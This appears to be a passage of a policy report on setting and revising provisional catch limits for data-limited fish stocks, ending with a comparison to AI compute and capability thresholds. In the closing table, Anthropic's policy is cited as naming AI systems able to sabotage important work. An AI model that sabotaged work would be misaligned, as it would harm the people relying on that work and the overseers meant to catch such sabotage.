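Studies apply the 5% risk limit differently. Fischer and colleagues averaged the risk over all years and runs. With an average, a rule can pass even when the early risk is high. For example, a risk of 30% in the first five years and 2% in the other 45 averages 4.8%. Amaro and colleagues describe a study of sole off Spain and Portugal in which scientists tuned their rules using the highest risk in any of the last ten years, which leaves out the early years. Amaro and colleagues concede that the choice of risk threshold, biomass limit and time horizon is somewhat arbitrary, particularly in generic simulations.

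### The 2016 tests of the buffer and the 2 over 3 rule

ICES used its 20% precautionary buffer for several years before it could test it. Carl O'Brien, who co-chaired the October 2016 workshop that ran the tests, told ICES's news service that the 20% had been "arbitrarily assumed". ICES used the buffer because, when it introduced its data-limited methods, the cap on yearly changes alone could have produced higher catch advice than the previous approach. The simulations suggested that a 25% buffer would be safer. Combined with the 20% cap, it would have raised the largest possible cut from 36% to 40%.

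ICES nevertheless kept the buffer at 20%. In 2021, Fischer and colleagues described the current rule as a 20% cut that ICES could apply at most once every three years.

The same round of tests showed that better detection of stocks in poor condition would have helped more than a larger buffer. ICES was supposed to apply the buffer only to these stocks, defined as those with F above FMSY or biomass below half of BMSY. Scientists ran 36 million assessments on 12 simulated stocks to test how well a surplus production model could identify them. The model correctly classified 99% of the stocks in good condition but only 42% of those in poor condition. On average, a stock in poor condition would therefore have had its catch advice cut by about 8% with a 20% buffer, or about 10% with a 25% one.

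The workshop was more positive about the 2 over 3 rule. In the simulations, it led to faster recovery and more stable catches than the "3 over 5" version, which many scientists had come to prefer, especially for skates and rays, because it used a longer series. The 2 over 3 rule also gave a lower probability of biomass falling below half of BMSY, so O'Brien proposed reinforcing its use. The workshop also judged the 20% cap on changes appropriate.

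These tests showed that the 2 over 3 rule was safer than one alternative. Whether it was safe enough was a separate question.

### Tests on 29 model stocks

From 2020, Fischer and co-authors tested ICES's rules on a much wider range of stocks. They built 29 model stocks based on the life histories of real ones, ranging from a slow-growing anglerfish (growth rate k of 0.08 a year) to sandeel (k of 1). Recruitment varied randomly, and in about one year in three it was more than 1.8 times or less than 0.55 times the expected number. Surveys and length data had random errors of about 20%.

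Fischer and colleagues simulated two fishing histories for each stock. In the "one-way" history, boats fished at half of FMSY for 75 years, then increased fishing over 25 years until it reached 80% of the rate that would eventually wipe out the stock. The stock was therefore badly depleted and declining when the rule was first applied. In the "random" history, fishing pressure rose, fell or stayed level, and stocks started at many different sizes. They then applied the rule for 50 years, with 500 runs per stock.

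They set the biomass limit at the point where recruitment falls to 70% of its unfished level. This is about 16% of unfished spawning biomass if steepness is 0.75, as they assumed.

The 2 over 3 rule has no target, so its results depended heavily on a stock's fishing history. After the one-way history, stocks stayed at or below BMSY, and the risk of being below the limit was generally high. Fischer and colleagues recommended phasing the rule out, but it remained ICES's standard method for category 3 stocks until 2021.

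The rfb rule, its main successor, also failed in its original form, which had no multiplier. In slides summarising the results, Fischer called both the existing strategy and the default rfb rule not precautionary, but noted that scientists could tune the rfb rule.

A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, tuned the rule. It tried 100 versions, kept and recombined the best, made a few random changes, and repeated this for up to 100 generations. For most stocks, the best versions used the newest survey instead of one from the year before. For pollack, updating the advice every two years worked better than updating it every year, because the score also rewarded stable catches.

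In their later study of the harvest-rate rule, Fischer and colleagues built the 5% limit into the score. A perfect rule scores 0. Other rules lose points when biomass differs from BMSY, when catches differ from MSY, and when catches change a lot. They also lose up to five points if the risk is too high, with almost none lost at 5%, 2.5 at 6% and nearly all five at 7%. The table gives scores for three of the stocks.

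| Rule | Pollack (k = 0.19), random history | Pollack, one-way history | Whiting (k = 0.38), one-way | Herring (k = 0.61), one-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fishing | −4.7 | −4.7 | −6.2 | −6.6 |
| 2 over 3 | −5.8 | −5.6 | −7.2 | −7.2 |
| rfb, no multiplier | −6.1 | −6.0 | −6.6 | −7.2 |
| rfb, tuned multiplier | −3.5 | −3.5 | −6.1 | −6.3 |
| Harvest rate, no multiplier | −5.4 | −0.7 | −6.1 | −6.2 |
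| Harvest rate, tuned multiplier | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.8 | −6.0 |

The scores imply that the 2 over 3 rule and the untuned rfb rule both exceeded the 5% risk limit for all 29 stocks in both histories. For pollack, both rules scored worse than closing the fishery. That comparison depends on how heavily the score penalises risk, and it doesn't show whether a rule's risk was 7% or 50%.

The 2021 study's score had no such cut-off, and the 2 over 3 rule seemed to do better than the untuned rfb rule for most stocks. Scientists' view of the 2 over 3 rule later became less favourable, partly because later tests started from worse conditions and covered more species, and partly because scientists began to check whether each rule met a fixed standard instead of which rule was better.

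The later work also overturned the 2016 view of the cap by showing that a cap can prevent a rule from meeting the 5% risk limit when stocks are depleted. ICES's newer rules therefore suspend the cap when the index is below its trigger. For the slowest-growing anglerfish in the random history, no multiplier could bring the risk down to 5% until Fischer and colleagues removed the cap entirely.

The harvest-rate rule outperformed the equivalent version of the rfb rule in almost every comparison, and when tuned it gave higher catches for the same level of precaution. Without a multiplier, it worked well for pollack after the one-way history but failed after the random one, probably because some of the random histories included little or no light fishing from which to derive a target. A multiplier of 0.5 appeared precautionary for all stocks with a k below 0.45, although it reduced the catch from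 slower-growing ones.

### Short-lived species

Growth rate, k, was the best predictor of whether the rfb rule would work. Fischer, in *Linking the performance of a data-limited empirical catch rule to life-history traits*, advised against using it for stocks with a k of 0.32 or more. Fischer and colleagues tuned a version of the rule for each group of stocks, but this did not solve the problem. Scores improved by about two-thirds for slow and medium growers and by only 28% for fast growers. For whiting, the tuned rule scored −6.1, close to the −6.2 of a closed fishery, because it met the risk limit only by allowing hardly any catch.

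Most of a sprat or anchovy stock may be fish born in the last year or two, so a five-year trend is soon out of date. One poor year for young fish can also shrink the stock before the next advice is due.

*Workshop on Data-Limited Stocks of Short-Lived Species (WKDLSSLS3)* (Brooks, Citores and colleagues, 2021) recommended two interim replacements: a constant harvest rate tuned to the stock, and the 1 over 2 rule with a safeguard that cuts the advised catch when biomass is low.

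The 1 over 2 rule is fairly safe but tends to reduce catches over time, probably in part because it caps changes at 80%. If the index crashes and the rule cuts the advised catch by 80%, the next increase can restore it to at most 36% of its original level. The starting catch can also be too low. For sardine in the waters around southern Britain and Ireland, the default starting point was the average catch of the last two years, when boats had caught unusually little. Brooks and colleagues suggested that people who know the fishery should help choose the starting value.

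Other harvest-rate rules gave up less catch in the long term but carried more risk. Some brought the risk down to 25% or less in most cases, and below 20% in the long term, which is still several times the usual criterion. Brooks and colleagues described their work as unfinished.

### Deep-sea and other slow-growing species

Slow-growing fish cause the opposite problem, because a stock that matures late and has few young recovers slowly from any mistake. The most recent tests of ICES's rules for such species concern category 2, where scientists fit the surplus production model SPiCT. The model gives a range of possible catches, and ICES normally advises the 35th percentile, which has a 35% chance of being above the catch that would meet the target. The median would be too high about half the time.

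This makes the catch depend on how uncertain the assessment is (Kokkalis, Mildenberger and Berg, 2024, *Robust management procedures and advice for data limited stocks (RoMA)*). The table shows the advised catch as a share of the median catch, assuming possible catches follow a log-normal distribution.

| Uncertainty in the catch estimate (σ) | 35th percentile | 15th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
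| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

The arithmetic is the same as for the US buffer, but the Pacific council may accept a 45% chance of overfishing, so ICES's rule is stricter for the same uncertainty.

The percentile was chosen by simulation. *Implementing the precautionary approach into fisheries management* (2022) compared this kind of buffer with biomass thresholds below which a rule cuts fishing. Brooks and colleagues report that the study tested more than 80 rules on model stocks resembling anchovy, haddock and Greenland halibut, and that the better percentiles were between the 15th and the 45th.

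In 2024, an ICES workshop found that the 35th percentile was too generous for vulnerable species. Amaro and colleagues report a 2025 follow-up that simulated four species from the Azores: blackspot seabream, red porgy, forkbeard and blackbelly rosefish. Percentiles from the 5th to the 15th kept the long-term risk of falling below 20% of unfished biomass under 5% for all four. The 15th percentile did at least as well as the 35th on both risk and long-term yield. Catching less at first need not reduce long-term yield, because it allows an overfished stock to recover and produce more later.

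Amaro and colleagues concluded that advice for vulnerable species should not exceed the 15th percentile. They also found that starting to cut fishing when biomass falls below BMSY, instead of below half of BMSY, gave slightly higher yields and lower risk. They did not change the rule, because they had tested only four stocks, all heavily overfished at the start, and they asked for simulations with other starting conditions. That was sensible, since the 2 over 3 rule's performance had also depended on the stocks' initial condition.

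It is still unclear which stocks the new percentile applies to, because ICES has no agreed definition of a vulnerable species. One working group can therefore apply the 35th percentile to a stock that another would consider vulnerable. For a σ of 1, using the 35th percentile instead of the new one would nearly double the advised catch.

### Equal risk with poorer data

Risk equivalence means that a poorly known stock should face no greater risk of depletion than a well-known one. When data are poor, the catch should therefore be smaller to leave a larger safety margin, and the margin should shrink as the data improve. This gives the fishing industry a reason to support better monitoring. Amaro and colleagues add that management should be no more cautious with data-limited fisheries than equal risk requires.

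ICES's present rules achieve this only in part. The percentile rule for category 2 is closest in design because its margin grows with the measured uncertainty, but an assessment can underestimate that uncertainty. The rule also needed the lower percentile for slow-growing species.

In category 3, the margin comes mostly from fixed multipliers, which don't change with the precision of the survey. Two stocks with the same growth rate get the same multiplier even if one survey is much noisier. In their tests on pollack, Fischer and colleagues found that more observation error led to smaller stocks, lower catches and higher risk. A fixed multiplier therefore leaves the stock exposed to some of the risk from poor data.

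Iberian sole is a useful check because it is a single stock that scientists have studied in some detail. The rfb rule cut the catch advice for this stock by 36% in 2021 and 35% in 2023, although several length-based assessments suggested that fishing was sustainable. In simulations of the stock by Amaro and colleagues, advice under the rule fell for the first half of the period and then settled at about 60% of MSY, or lower in some models. The risk was still above the criterion in the first years, even though the stock started at BMSY, so the fishery gave up much of its catch without getting the protection meant to justify the loss.

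The weakest results are for stocks with the least information. ICES's rule for categories 5 and 6, which makes a 20% cut every three years, does not meet the 5% criterion. Short-lived stocks often miss it too. Well-known stocks are an imperfect standard of comparison, since ICES's usual MSY rule did not fully meet the precautionary standard in simulations of western Channel plaice.

Ministers can also undo a safety margin by setting quotas above the scientific advice. In recommendations on EU quotas for 2025, the campaign group ClientEarth and its partners reported that quotas exceeded precautionary advice for data-limited stocks 44% of the time and MSY-based advice for fully assessed stocks 20% of the time. So even if the rules for both kinds of stock carry equal risk in a simulation, data-limited stocks may face more risk in practice.

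### The failures that nobody simulates

The main objection to MSE is that a simulation contains only the failures its designers imagined. The 5% risk is calculated for model stocks, and it applies to a real stock only if the models include one close to it. For orange roughy, scientists running simulations in the early 1980s would probably have used a natural mortality of 0.10, which they believed was cautious. A rule tuned on those models could have met the 5% criterion while allowing far more fishing than the real fish could withstand. Adding more runs would have made the result look more precise without correcting the error.

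Simplifications in a model can have a similar effect. For sprat in the English Channel, scientists first tested a constant harvest rate in a model with one time step per year. A later model that included seasonal growth and fishing supported the chosen rate of 8.57%, but Brooks and colleagues concluded that yearly models probably underestimate the risk of higher rates and overestimate the catch from lower ones.

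Scientists respond with robustness tests, in which they change the assumptions and check whether the rule still works. For pollack, Fischer and colleagues varied steepness from 0.2 to 1, along with recruitment, survey error and the initial size of the stock. After the one-way history, the risk under the harvest-rate rule was about 3% and rose substantially only when steepness was below 0.5. Managers therefore don't need to know whether steepness is 0.7 or 0.9, which is hard to tell from data on a half-fished stock, as long as they are confident that it isn't 0.4. The initial size of the stock mattered more, and with the default settings, depleted stocks tended to stay depleted.

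A stronger test is to tune a rule on some models and check it on others. For western Channel plaice, scientists tuned a rule on seven of 14 models, then checked that it still beat the alternatives under the other seven. A rule that works only under the assumptions used to tune it is likely to fail such a test.

These tests answer a good part of the objection. If a rule works across a wide range of steepness and starting conditions, it can be safe even if scientists are wrong about both. But scientists choose the range, and they can't vary something they haven't thought of. The generic studies also left out some known uncertainties. Fischer and colleagues acknowledged that, for simplicity, they had not explored uncertainty in each stock's growth, maturity and natural mortality. The harvest-rate rule also requires a survey that keeps working the same way. A constant bias does no harm, because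 it affects the target and the index equally, but a new net or a shift in where the fish live would make the catch limit wrong from then on.

Simulations are more reliable for comparing rules than for measuring risk. If two rules are tested on the same model stocks, an unrealistic assumption will often affect both, so their ranking may still be right even if the risk percentages are wrong. Amaro and colleagues make the same point about the stocks with the least data. A failed test is also more informative than a passed one. A rule that lets biomass collapse in a simplified model with regular surveys and full compliance is unlikely to do better in a real fishery. A rule that passes may still fail under conditions the model left out. For this reason, Fischer and colleagues recommended that scientists continue to monitor stock size and fishing pressure after adopting a rule that has passed.

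## Monitoring the fishery and revising the provisional value

A rule that passes every simulation still depends on guesses about the real stock, and only new data can correct them. The Fish Stocks Agreement requires enhanced monitoring for this reason, but it doesn't specify which extra data states should collect. Annex I comes closest to a list, but it sets the ordinary data-collection standard for every fishery under the treaty.

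### The data duties in Annex I

The *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement* (1995, unofficial copy from the Centre for International Law) sets out duties of varying strength in Annex I. States "shall" collect catch and effort for each fleet, the total catch of every species, discards, and the place and time of fishing. They must collect lengths, ages, growth data and surveys only "where appropriate". They "should" set up ways to verify the data, such as satellite tracking, onboard observers, landing reports and port sampling. The treaty's main text is firmer on verification, obliging states to require it for their vessels on the high seas. It also treats failure to keep accurate catch records as a serious violation, like fishing in a closed area.

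For a data-limited stock, the data that states collect only "where appropriate" are often the most useful.

| Data | Duty in Annex I | Provisional value that scientists could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Catches since the fishery began, with discards | Shall | A fraction of the recent average catch |
| Effort by fleet and gear | Shall | A catch-only limit, if catch rates follow biomass |
| Lengths of fish in the catch | Shall, where appropriate | The rb rule, which halves the advice because it has no target |
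| Ages and growth | Shall, where appropriate | A natural mortality borrowed from other species |
| Surveys of abundance | Shall, where appropriate | A guess at how depleted the stock is |

Nothing in the table can quickly replace a borrowed steepness value, because estimating steepness can take decades of data. Observers and port sampling don't directly replace any value, but scientists need them to check whether the other figures are right.

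Enhanced monitoring should first collect the data needed to check the guess that most affects the provisional value. For orange roughy, that guess was the natural mortality rate, which better logbooks could not have corrected.

### Antarctic toothfish, where boats must tag fish to be allowed to fish

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) makes data collection a condition of fishing. Areas with limited data on toothfish, a large, long-lived deep-water fish, generally have no research survey, so the fishing boats have to supply the data. In an exploratory fishery, CCAMLR sets the catch limit "not substantially above" the catch scientists need to obtain the required information.

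The first limit comes from an analogy. As CCAMLR (2024) explains, scientists take the biomass of a well-studied area and scale it by seabed area and catch rate:

biomass = biomass in the known area × ratio of seabed areas × ratio of catch rates

Suppose the known area holds 50,000 tonnes of toothfish, and a new block has a tenth of its seabed area and half its catch rate. The estimated stock in the block is 50,000 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2,500 tonnes. Boats may take 4% of that, or 100 tonnes. CCAMLR chose the 4% from the life history of toothfish and the harvest rates in its assessed stocks, so both the stock estimate and the harvest rate rely on data from outside the block.

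Crews must also tag and release three to five toothfish for every tonne they catch. In later seasons, the share of tagged fish in the catch provides a second estimate, which does not depend on the known area:

biomass = catch × (tagged fish in the sea + 1) / (tagged fish recaptured + 1)

At five tags per tonne, a catch of 100 tonnes leaves 500 tagged fish in the sea. If boats take another 100 tonnes the next season and find 20 tags, the estimated stock is 100 × 501/21, or about 2,390 tonnes, which supports the analogy. If they find 60 tags, the estimate is about 820 tonnes, and the first limit was three times too high.

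Random error shrinks as recaptures increase, from about 50% with four recaptures to roughly 22% with 20. At one tag per tonne, boats would expect only about four recaptures, so small fisheries need a higher tagging rate. CCAMLR's *Mesure de conservation 41-05 (2025)* (2025) requires five tags per tonne in Division 58.4.2, off East Antarctica, where the limit for 2025/26 is 281 tonnes. For the Ross Sea, CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 41-09 (2025)* (2025) requires three tags per tonne in a special research zone and one elsewhere. Because the Ross Sea limit is 3,278 tonnes, boats that catch the full amount there still release about 4,100 tagged fish, compared with 1,400 in Division 58.4.2.

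A crew could tag enough fish and still bias the data, for example by tagging only small ones, which are easier to handle. CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 41-01 (2021)* therefore requires an overlap of at least 60% between the lengths of the tagged fish and the lengths in the catch. If half the catch is small and half is large, and a crew tags only small fish, the overlap is 50% and the vessel fails. The 2025/26 version (CCAMLR, 2025, in French) keeps this threshold. Fish that a crew tags and releases don't count against the catch limit.

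As the data accumulate, the catch limit changes by up to 20% a year. In one of the two research blocks in Division 58.4.2, boats had recaptured enough tags, and 4% of the estimated biomass was 464 tonnes. The 20% cap held the recommended limit for 2025 to 124 tonnes, up from 103. In the other block, boats had recaptured too few tags and catch rates were falling, so the rule cut the limit from 206 tonnes to 165, although 4% of the estimated biomass would have been 344. For 2025/26, the limits moved another 20% in the same directions, to 149 and 132 tonnes. CCAMLR's *2025 trend analysis* (2025) confirms that its secretariat used the same decision rules for the 2026 season.

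This is close to the process in paragraph 6 of Annex II, in which managers set a provisional value by analogy, monitor the fishery, and then revise the value. The permission under the measure for Division 58.4.2 also expires after one year, and the commission's Scientific Committee reviews the data.

The drawback is that stopping fishing also stops the supply of data. In the neighbouring Division 58.4.1, boats released 11,235 tagged toothfish between 2005 and 2018 and recaptured 57, according to the Scientific Committee's 2025 report for CCAMLR. There has been no exploratory fishing there since the 2018/19 season because members disagree about whether boats with different types of longline can produce comparable data. One scientist argued that the mixed gear might explain the low number of recaptures. All the other members replied that the number was not unusually low, and they supported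 an experiment to compare the types of gear. The experiment would do much to settle the dispute, but it can't begin without consensus.

### What to hold fixed and what to update

New data should change the estimate of the stock but should not automatically change the standard for judging it. If scientists recalculate a limit every year, it can fall as the stock declines.

For example, the generic rule sets the index trigger for western Channel plaice at 0.39. If the index fell to a new low of 0.20, this fixed trigger would cut the catch advice by about half. A trigger recalculated from the new low would drop to 0.28 (1.4 × 0.20) and cut the advice by only 29%. If the index fell to 0.10, the fixed trigger would cut the advice by about three quarters, but a recalculated trigger would still cut it by 29%, because that trigger would again be 1.4 times the index.

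The reference length can also change because it depends partly on the length at which boats start to catch the fish. Fischer shows that this length at first catch varied between 240 and 270 mm for plaice from 2014 to 2021. Recalculating every year would have made the reference length vary between 326 and 349 mm, even if the fish's growth had not changed. If boats switched to catching younger fish, the standard would become easier to meet while fishing became more harmful.

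This is why ICES's rules fix the trigger and the reference length in the first year, while scientists keep updating the survey index, catches and average fish length. The length at first capture should also stay constant unless the fishery or the data change substantially.

In 2025 it became clear that practice had diverged. Amaro and colleagues report that ICES's herring working group had found the guidelines unclear. For two herring stocks, one west of Scotland and the other west and north-west of Ireland, scientists had been recalculating both the length at first capture and the reference length every year. A recent formal review of both stocks evidently did not stop this. The group warned that fixing the values would change the reference point and, in some cases, the catch advice, and that any correction would probably affect other stocks too. Amaro and colleagues replied that the latest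 guidelines had already settled the matter. The scientists were following one plausible reading of an unclear document, and nobody seems to have intended to loosen the limits.

ICES's group on sharks, skates and rays asked whether to update the length at first capture, which it had fixed using about three years of data, now that it had more. A longer series would probably give a better estimate, but changing the value would also change the standard. The workshop ran out of time and planned to leave the choice to the experts on each stock. A reasonable compromise is to recalculate at a scheduled review, publish the old and new values together, and choose the method before anyone calculates the catch it implies. This uses the new data without letting the limit change every year.

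Keeping a trigger at a fixed number is sometimes a mistake. Some survey indices come from a statistical model that re-estimates the whole series whenever scientists add a year of data, so a trigger of 0.39 from the old series may mean something different in the new one. Fischer's software lets scientists fix the year of the lowest index instead. If that year is 2007, the trigger is always 1.4 times the latest estimate for 2007.

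Real changes in the sea are harder to deal with. If a stock has become less productive, a limit from earlier decades may be wrong. Amaro and colleagues discuss ways to let reference points vary over time, for example for eastern Baltic cod. But if a stock only seems less productive because fishing has removed its spawners, lowering the limit would make overfishing look normal.

### The 2024 review of western Channel plaice

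ICES reviews its method for a stock at a benchmark, a workshop where scientists can replace the data, the model or the rule. Western Channel plaice had a benchmark in 2024, two years after ICES first used the generic rfb rule to give advice on it.

The data were still too uncertain for a full assessment, which would have been the obvious improvement. ICES lists problems with the stock's boundaries, migration, catches and natural mortality. In the eastern Channel, for example, boats catch migrating western plaice along with fish from two other stocks, and ICES has to assume how many belong to each.

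The scientists chose to improve the rule instead. Angelini, Berg and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmark workshop for selected plaice stocks (WKBPLAICE)* that they tuned the harvest-rate (chr) rule on seven of their 14 model stocks. The review changed most of the calculation.

| | Generic rfb rule, advice for 2023 and 2024 | Tuned chr rule, advice for 2026 and 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Previous catch advice | Mean survey index of the last two years |
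| Target | Average length of 344 mm in the catch | 1,424 tonnes of dead fish per unit of index |
| Index trigger | 0.39 (1.4 × the 2007 low) | 1.04 (3.7 × the 2007 low) |
| Precautionary multiplier | 0.95 | 1 |
| Discards | No allowance for survival | Half survive |

The index averaged 0.73 in 2023 and 2024, nearly twice the old trigger of 0.39 but 30% below the new one of 1.04, so the stock now counted as below its trigger rather than above it. On the current index series, the yearly value was below the old trigger in only two of the 22 years since 2003 and below the new one in 16.

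The biomass safeguard, b, is 0.73 divided by 1.04, or 0.70. The calculation is then:

0.73 × 1,424 × 0.70 = about 722 tonnes of dead catch

ICES uses unrounded figures, and the rounded ones give 728. Boats discard about 34% of the plaice they catch, and ICES assumes that half of the discarded fish survive, so about 17% of the catch survives. Dividing 722 by the remaining 0.83 gives roughly 870 tonnes, and ICES's exact figure is 872. ICES had advised 927 tonnes for both 2025 and 2026, but it replaced the 2026 figure in June 2025.

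The total fell by 6%, but the weight of fish that die fell by 10%, from 804 tonnes to 722. The new calculation assumes boats throw back a larger share of the catch, so more of it survives.

The higher trigger caused the cut. With the old trigger, b would have been 1 and the same target would have given about 1,030 tonnes of dead catch. The 20% limit on increases would have reduced that to 965 tonnes, which is still a third more than 722 tonnes.

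The new trigger also makes the rule respond more sharply when the stock is small. Below the trigger, the index enters the calculation twice, once directly and once through b, so the catch falls with the square of the index. If the index halved to about 0.36, the dead catch would fall to a quarter, or about 180 tonnes.

Angelini and colleagues found that the high trigger helped the stock recover faster from low levels. This helps explain why long-term catches in the simulations were higher than under the old rule, even though the first advice was lower. They suggested examining whether high triggers would help other stocks. Other stocks still use the default of 1.4, but results from one tuned stock are not enough evidence to change it for all of them.

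The revised values are still provisional. ICES lists the biomass limit for this stock as "not defined". The trigger of 1.04 is the setting that worked best in simulations, and nobody has measured a danger point at that level. The assumed survival rate of discarded plaice also matters. Angelini and colleagues considered other rates, but if all the discards died, a catch of 872 tonnes would kill 21% more fish than the rule intends.

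The stock recovery predicted by the simulations also depends on boats keeping to the advised catch. ICES currently estimates that boats caught 1,660 tonnes in 2023 and 1,336 tonnes in 2024, above the advised 1,219 tonnes in both years.

### How revision goes wrong

The plaice revision went fairly well because the stock had a yearly survey, a scheduled review and scientists with time to run simulations. Many stocks lack at least one of these.

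**Nobody has to revise the value.** The South East Atlantic Fisheries Organisation (SEAFO) sets catch limits for alfonsino and armourhead, two fish that live around seamounts. According to Amaro and colleagues, the evidence comes from fishing between 2010 and 2013, and nobody has targeted either species there for more than ten years. The alfonsino limit is a three-year average catch. Without fishing, there are no new data to prompt a revision. The limits do little harm while nobody is fishing, but a fleet that returned could fish under limits based on data more than a decade old.

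CCAMLR has a partial solution for toothfish research blocks where nobody has recently fished. It carries the old catch limit forward for at most five years, after which scientists have to evaluate the limit again by other means.

**Data collection and analysis are often underfunded.** Angola has run research surveys since 1985, but its sampling of commercial catches leaves out the artisanal fleet. Amaro and colleagues report that the resulting estimates for sardinella, a small open-water fish, put fishing mortality unrealistically high relative to natural mortality. A revision based on those estimates could be worse than the provisional value. A study of 27 Japanese stocks found reasonably good data but too few analysts and too little money. Even well-funded bodies run short of resources. ICES could not afford to act on a recommendation to improve how it standardises catch rates, and CCAMLR's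 Scientific Committee described an urgent need for more stable funding.

Sometimes work that could replace a provisional value goes unreviewed. Scientists have been building simulations for Iberian sole, a stock for which following the generic rule meant forgoing much of the possible catch. The relevant expert group proposed a benchmark, but ICES's oversight group seems to have rejected it because the scientists were already presenting the work at the data-limited workshop. That workshop has no capacity to review methods for individual stocks in detail, so the generic rule remains in place until some other group reviews the work.

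SEAFO's rule for Patagonian toothfish, adopted in 2015, adjusts the catch limit to follow the trend in catch rates, but by no more than 5% a year. If the limit were twice what the stock could sustain, halving it would take 14 consecutive cuts, compared with four at CCAMLR's 20% steps. SEAFO also has a tagging programme, but boats have recaptured too few tagged fish for scientists to use the results in assessments.

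**Members loosen the rules without new evidence.** CCAMLR set an interim catch limit of 620,000 tonnes for krill in the southwest Atlantic, based on the largest past catches, until scientists know more about how the fishery affects the ecosystem. A second measure spread the catch over a wider area, but in 2024 members failed to agree on renewing it, according to ASOC's *Krill fishing in the Southern Ocean is breaking records and raising alarm* (2025), a post by a coalition of conservation groups. In August 2025 the fishery reached its annual limit for the first time and closed early.

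Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) reports that members again did not restore the measure, and that there was a new push to raise the krill harvest drastically. The head of Aker BioMarine, which took nearly 64% of the krill catch in 2023, told Mongabay that the company would work towards both marine protected areas and higher catch limits. A higher limit could be legitimate if better data supported it. But the measure that spread out the catch ended because members could not agree to keep it, and no study had shown that it was unnecessary.

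The same consensus rule had the opposite effect on toothfish in Division 58.4.1. Boats may fish there only if members agree on a research plan, so disagreement stopped the fishing. For krill, members had to agree to renew a restriction, and when they didn't, it expired and fishing continued without it. An expiry date forces members to reconsider a provisional limit, but it protects the stock only if the rule that applies afterwards is at least as strict.

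## How AI thresholds are set and revised today

Two kinds of AI threshold were in force in December 2026. Legislators in the EU and California based theirs on computing power, which developers can estimate before they train a model. AI companies based theirs on capabilities, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Capability thresholds are more closely tied to the danger, but someone has to test whether a model has reached them, and the tests are often inconclusive.

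### Computing power as a proxy

A data centre training a model at 4 × 10^18 useful arithmetic operations a second would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days and California's threshold of 10^26 in about 290 days.

According to the European Commission's page *Article 51*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Companies that provide models with high impact capabilities must test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this category, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

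California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million (National Law Review). These companies must publish a safety framework that includes how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. California therefore uses compute and revenue to determine which companies must have capability thresholds, but lets the companies decide what those thresholds are.

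Compute is a proxy for capability, much as natural mortality is a proxy for FMSY. In its 2024 review of its own policy, Anthropic observed that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, which gives some support for using this proxy. But better algorithms also improve models, and a count of operations doesn't measure that improvement.

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustrative example in which compute grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so models improve as though compute had grown ninefold. If algorithms did improve at that rate every year, a developer in 2026 would need only 3.7 × 10^23 operations to match a model that needed 10^25 in 2023. That is one twenty-seventh of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption.

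Whether the threshold should fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models should rise as they advance, or it will eventually cover ordinary ones. The EU's definition suggests this purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger should fall as algorithms improve. California's fixed numbers for deaths and damage fit this second purpose better, although the law also calls the models it covers "frontier" models.

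Anthropic tried to use compute more precisely in its 2023 policy, which called for a sixfold scaling buffer between the models it tested and its capability thresholds. A year later, it admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence, so it switched to informal estimates. If a developer with full access to its own models can't tell how much more compute would take them over a threshold, regulators are unlikely to do better. Compute is a reasonable way to decide which developers need attention, but it is weak evidence that a particular model is dangerous or safe.

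### Who can change the compute thresholds

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and names algorithmic improvements as one reason, but it sets no deadline. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

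The European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In September, the copy of Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu still had the figure of 10^25.

California's Department of Technology must assess the evidence and recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that only the Legislature can adopt an update. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Commission, by contrast, can change its threshold itself but has no deadline for doing so.

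### How the companies word their thresholds

The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four thresholds. The wording below is shortened.

| What AI systems can do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Keep or strengthen its existing "ASL-3" protections, which include filters on dangerous requests and security controls |
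| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats |
| Sabotage important work in ways that irreversibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe | Publish what it knows about its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Log all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish the findings |

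Alongside these plans, the policy lists stronger measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. At the fourth threshold, for example, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a top-tier state could not use stolen models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these measures unilaterally.

Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which tests determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the company thinks AI is developing too quickly for that. Instead, the company assembles evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months, and its chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final judgement. The same two people propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting a trust that elects some of the company's directors.

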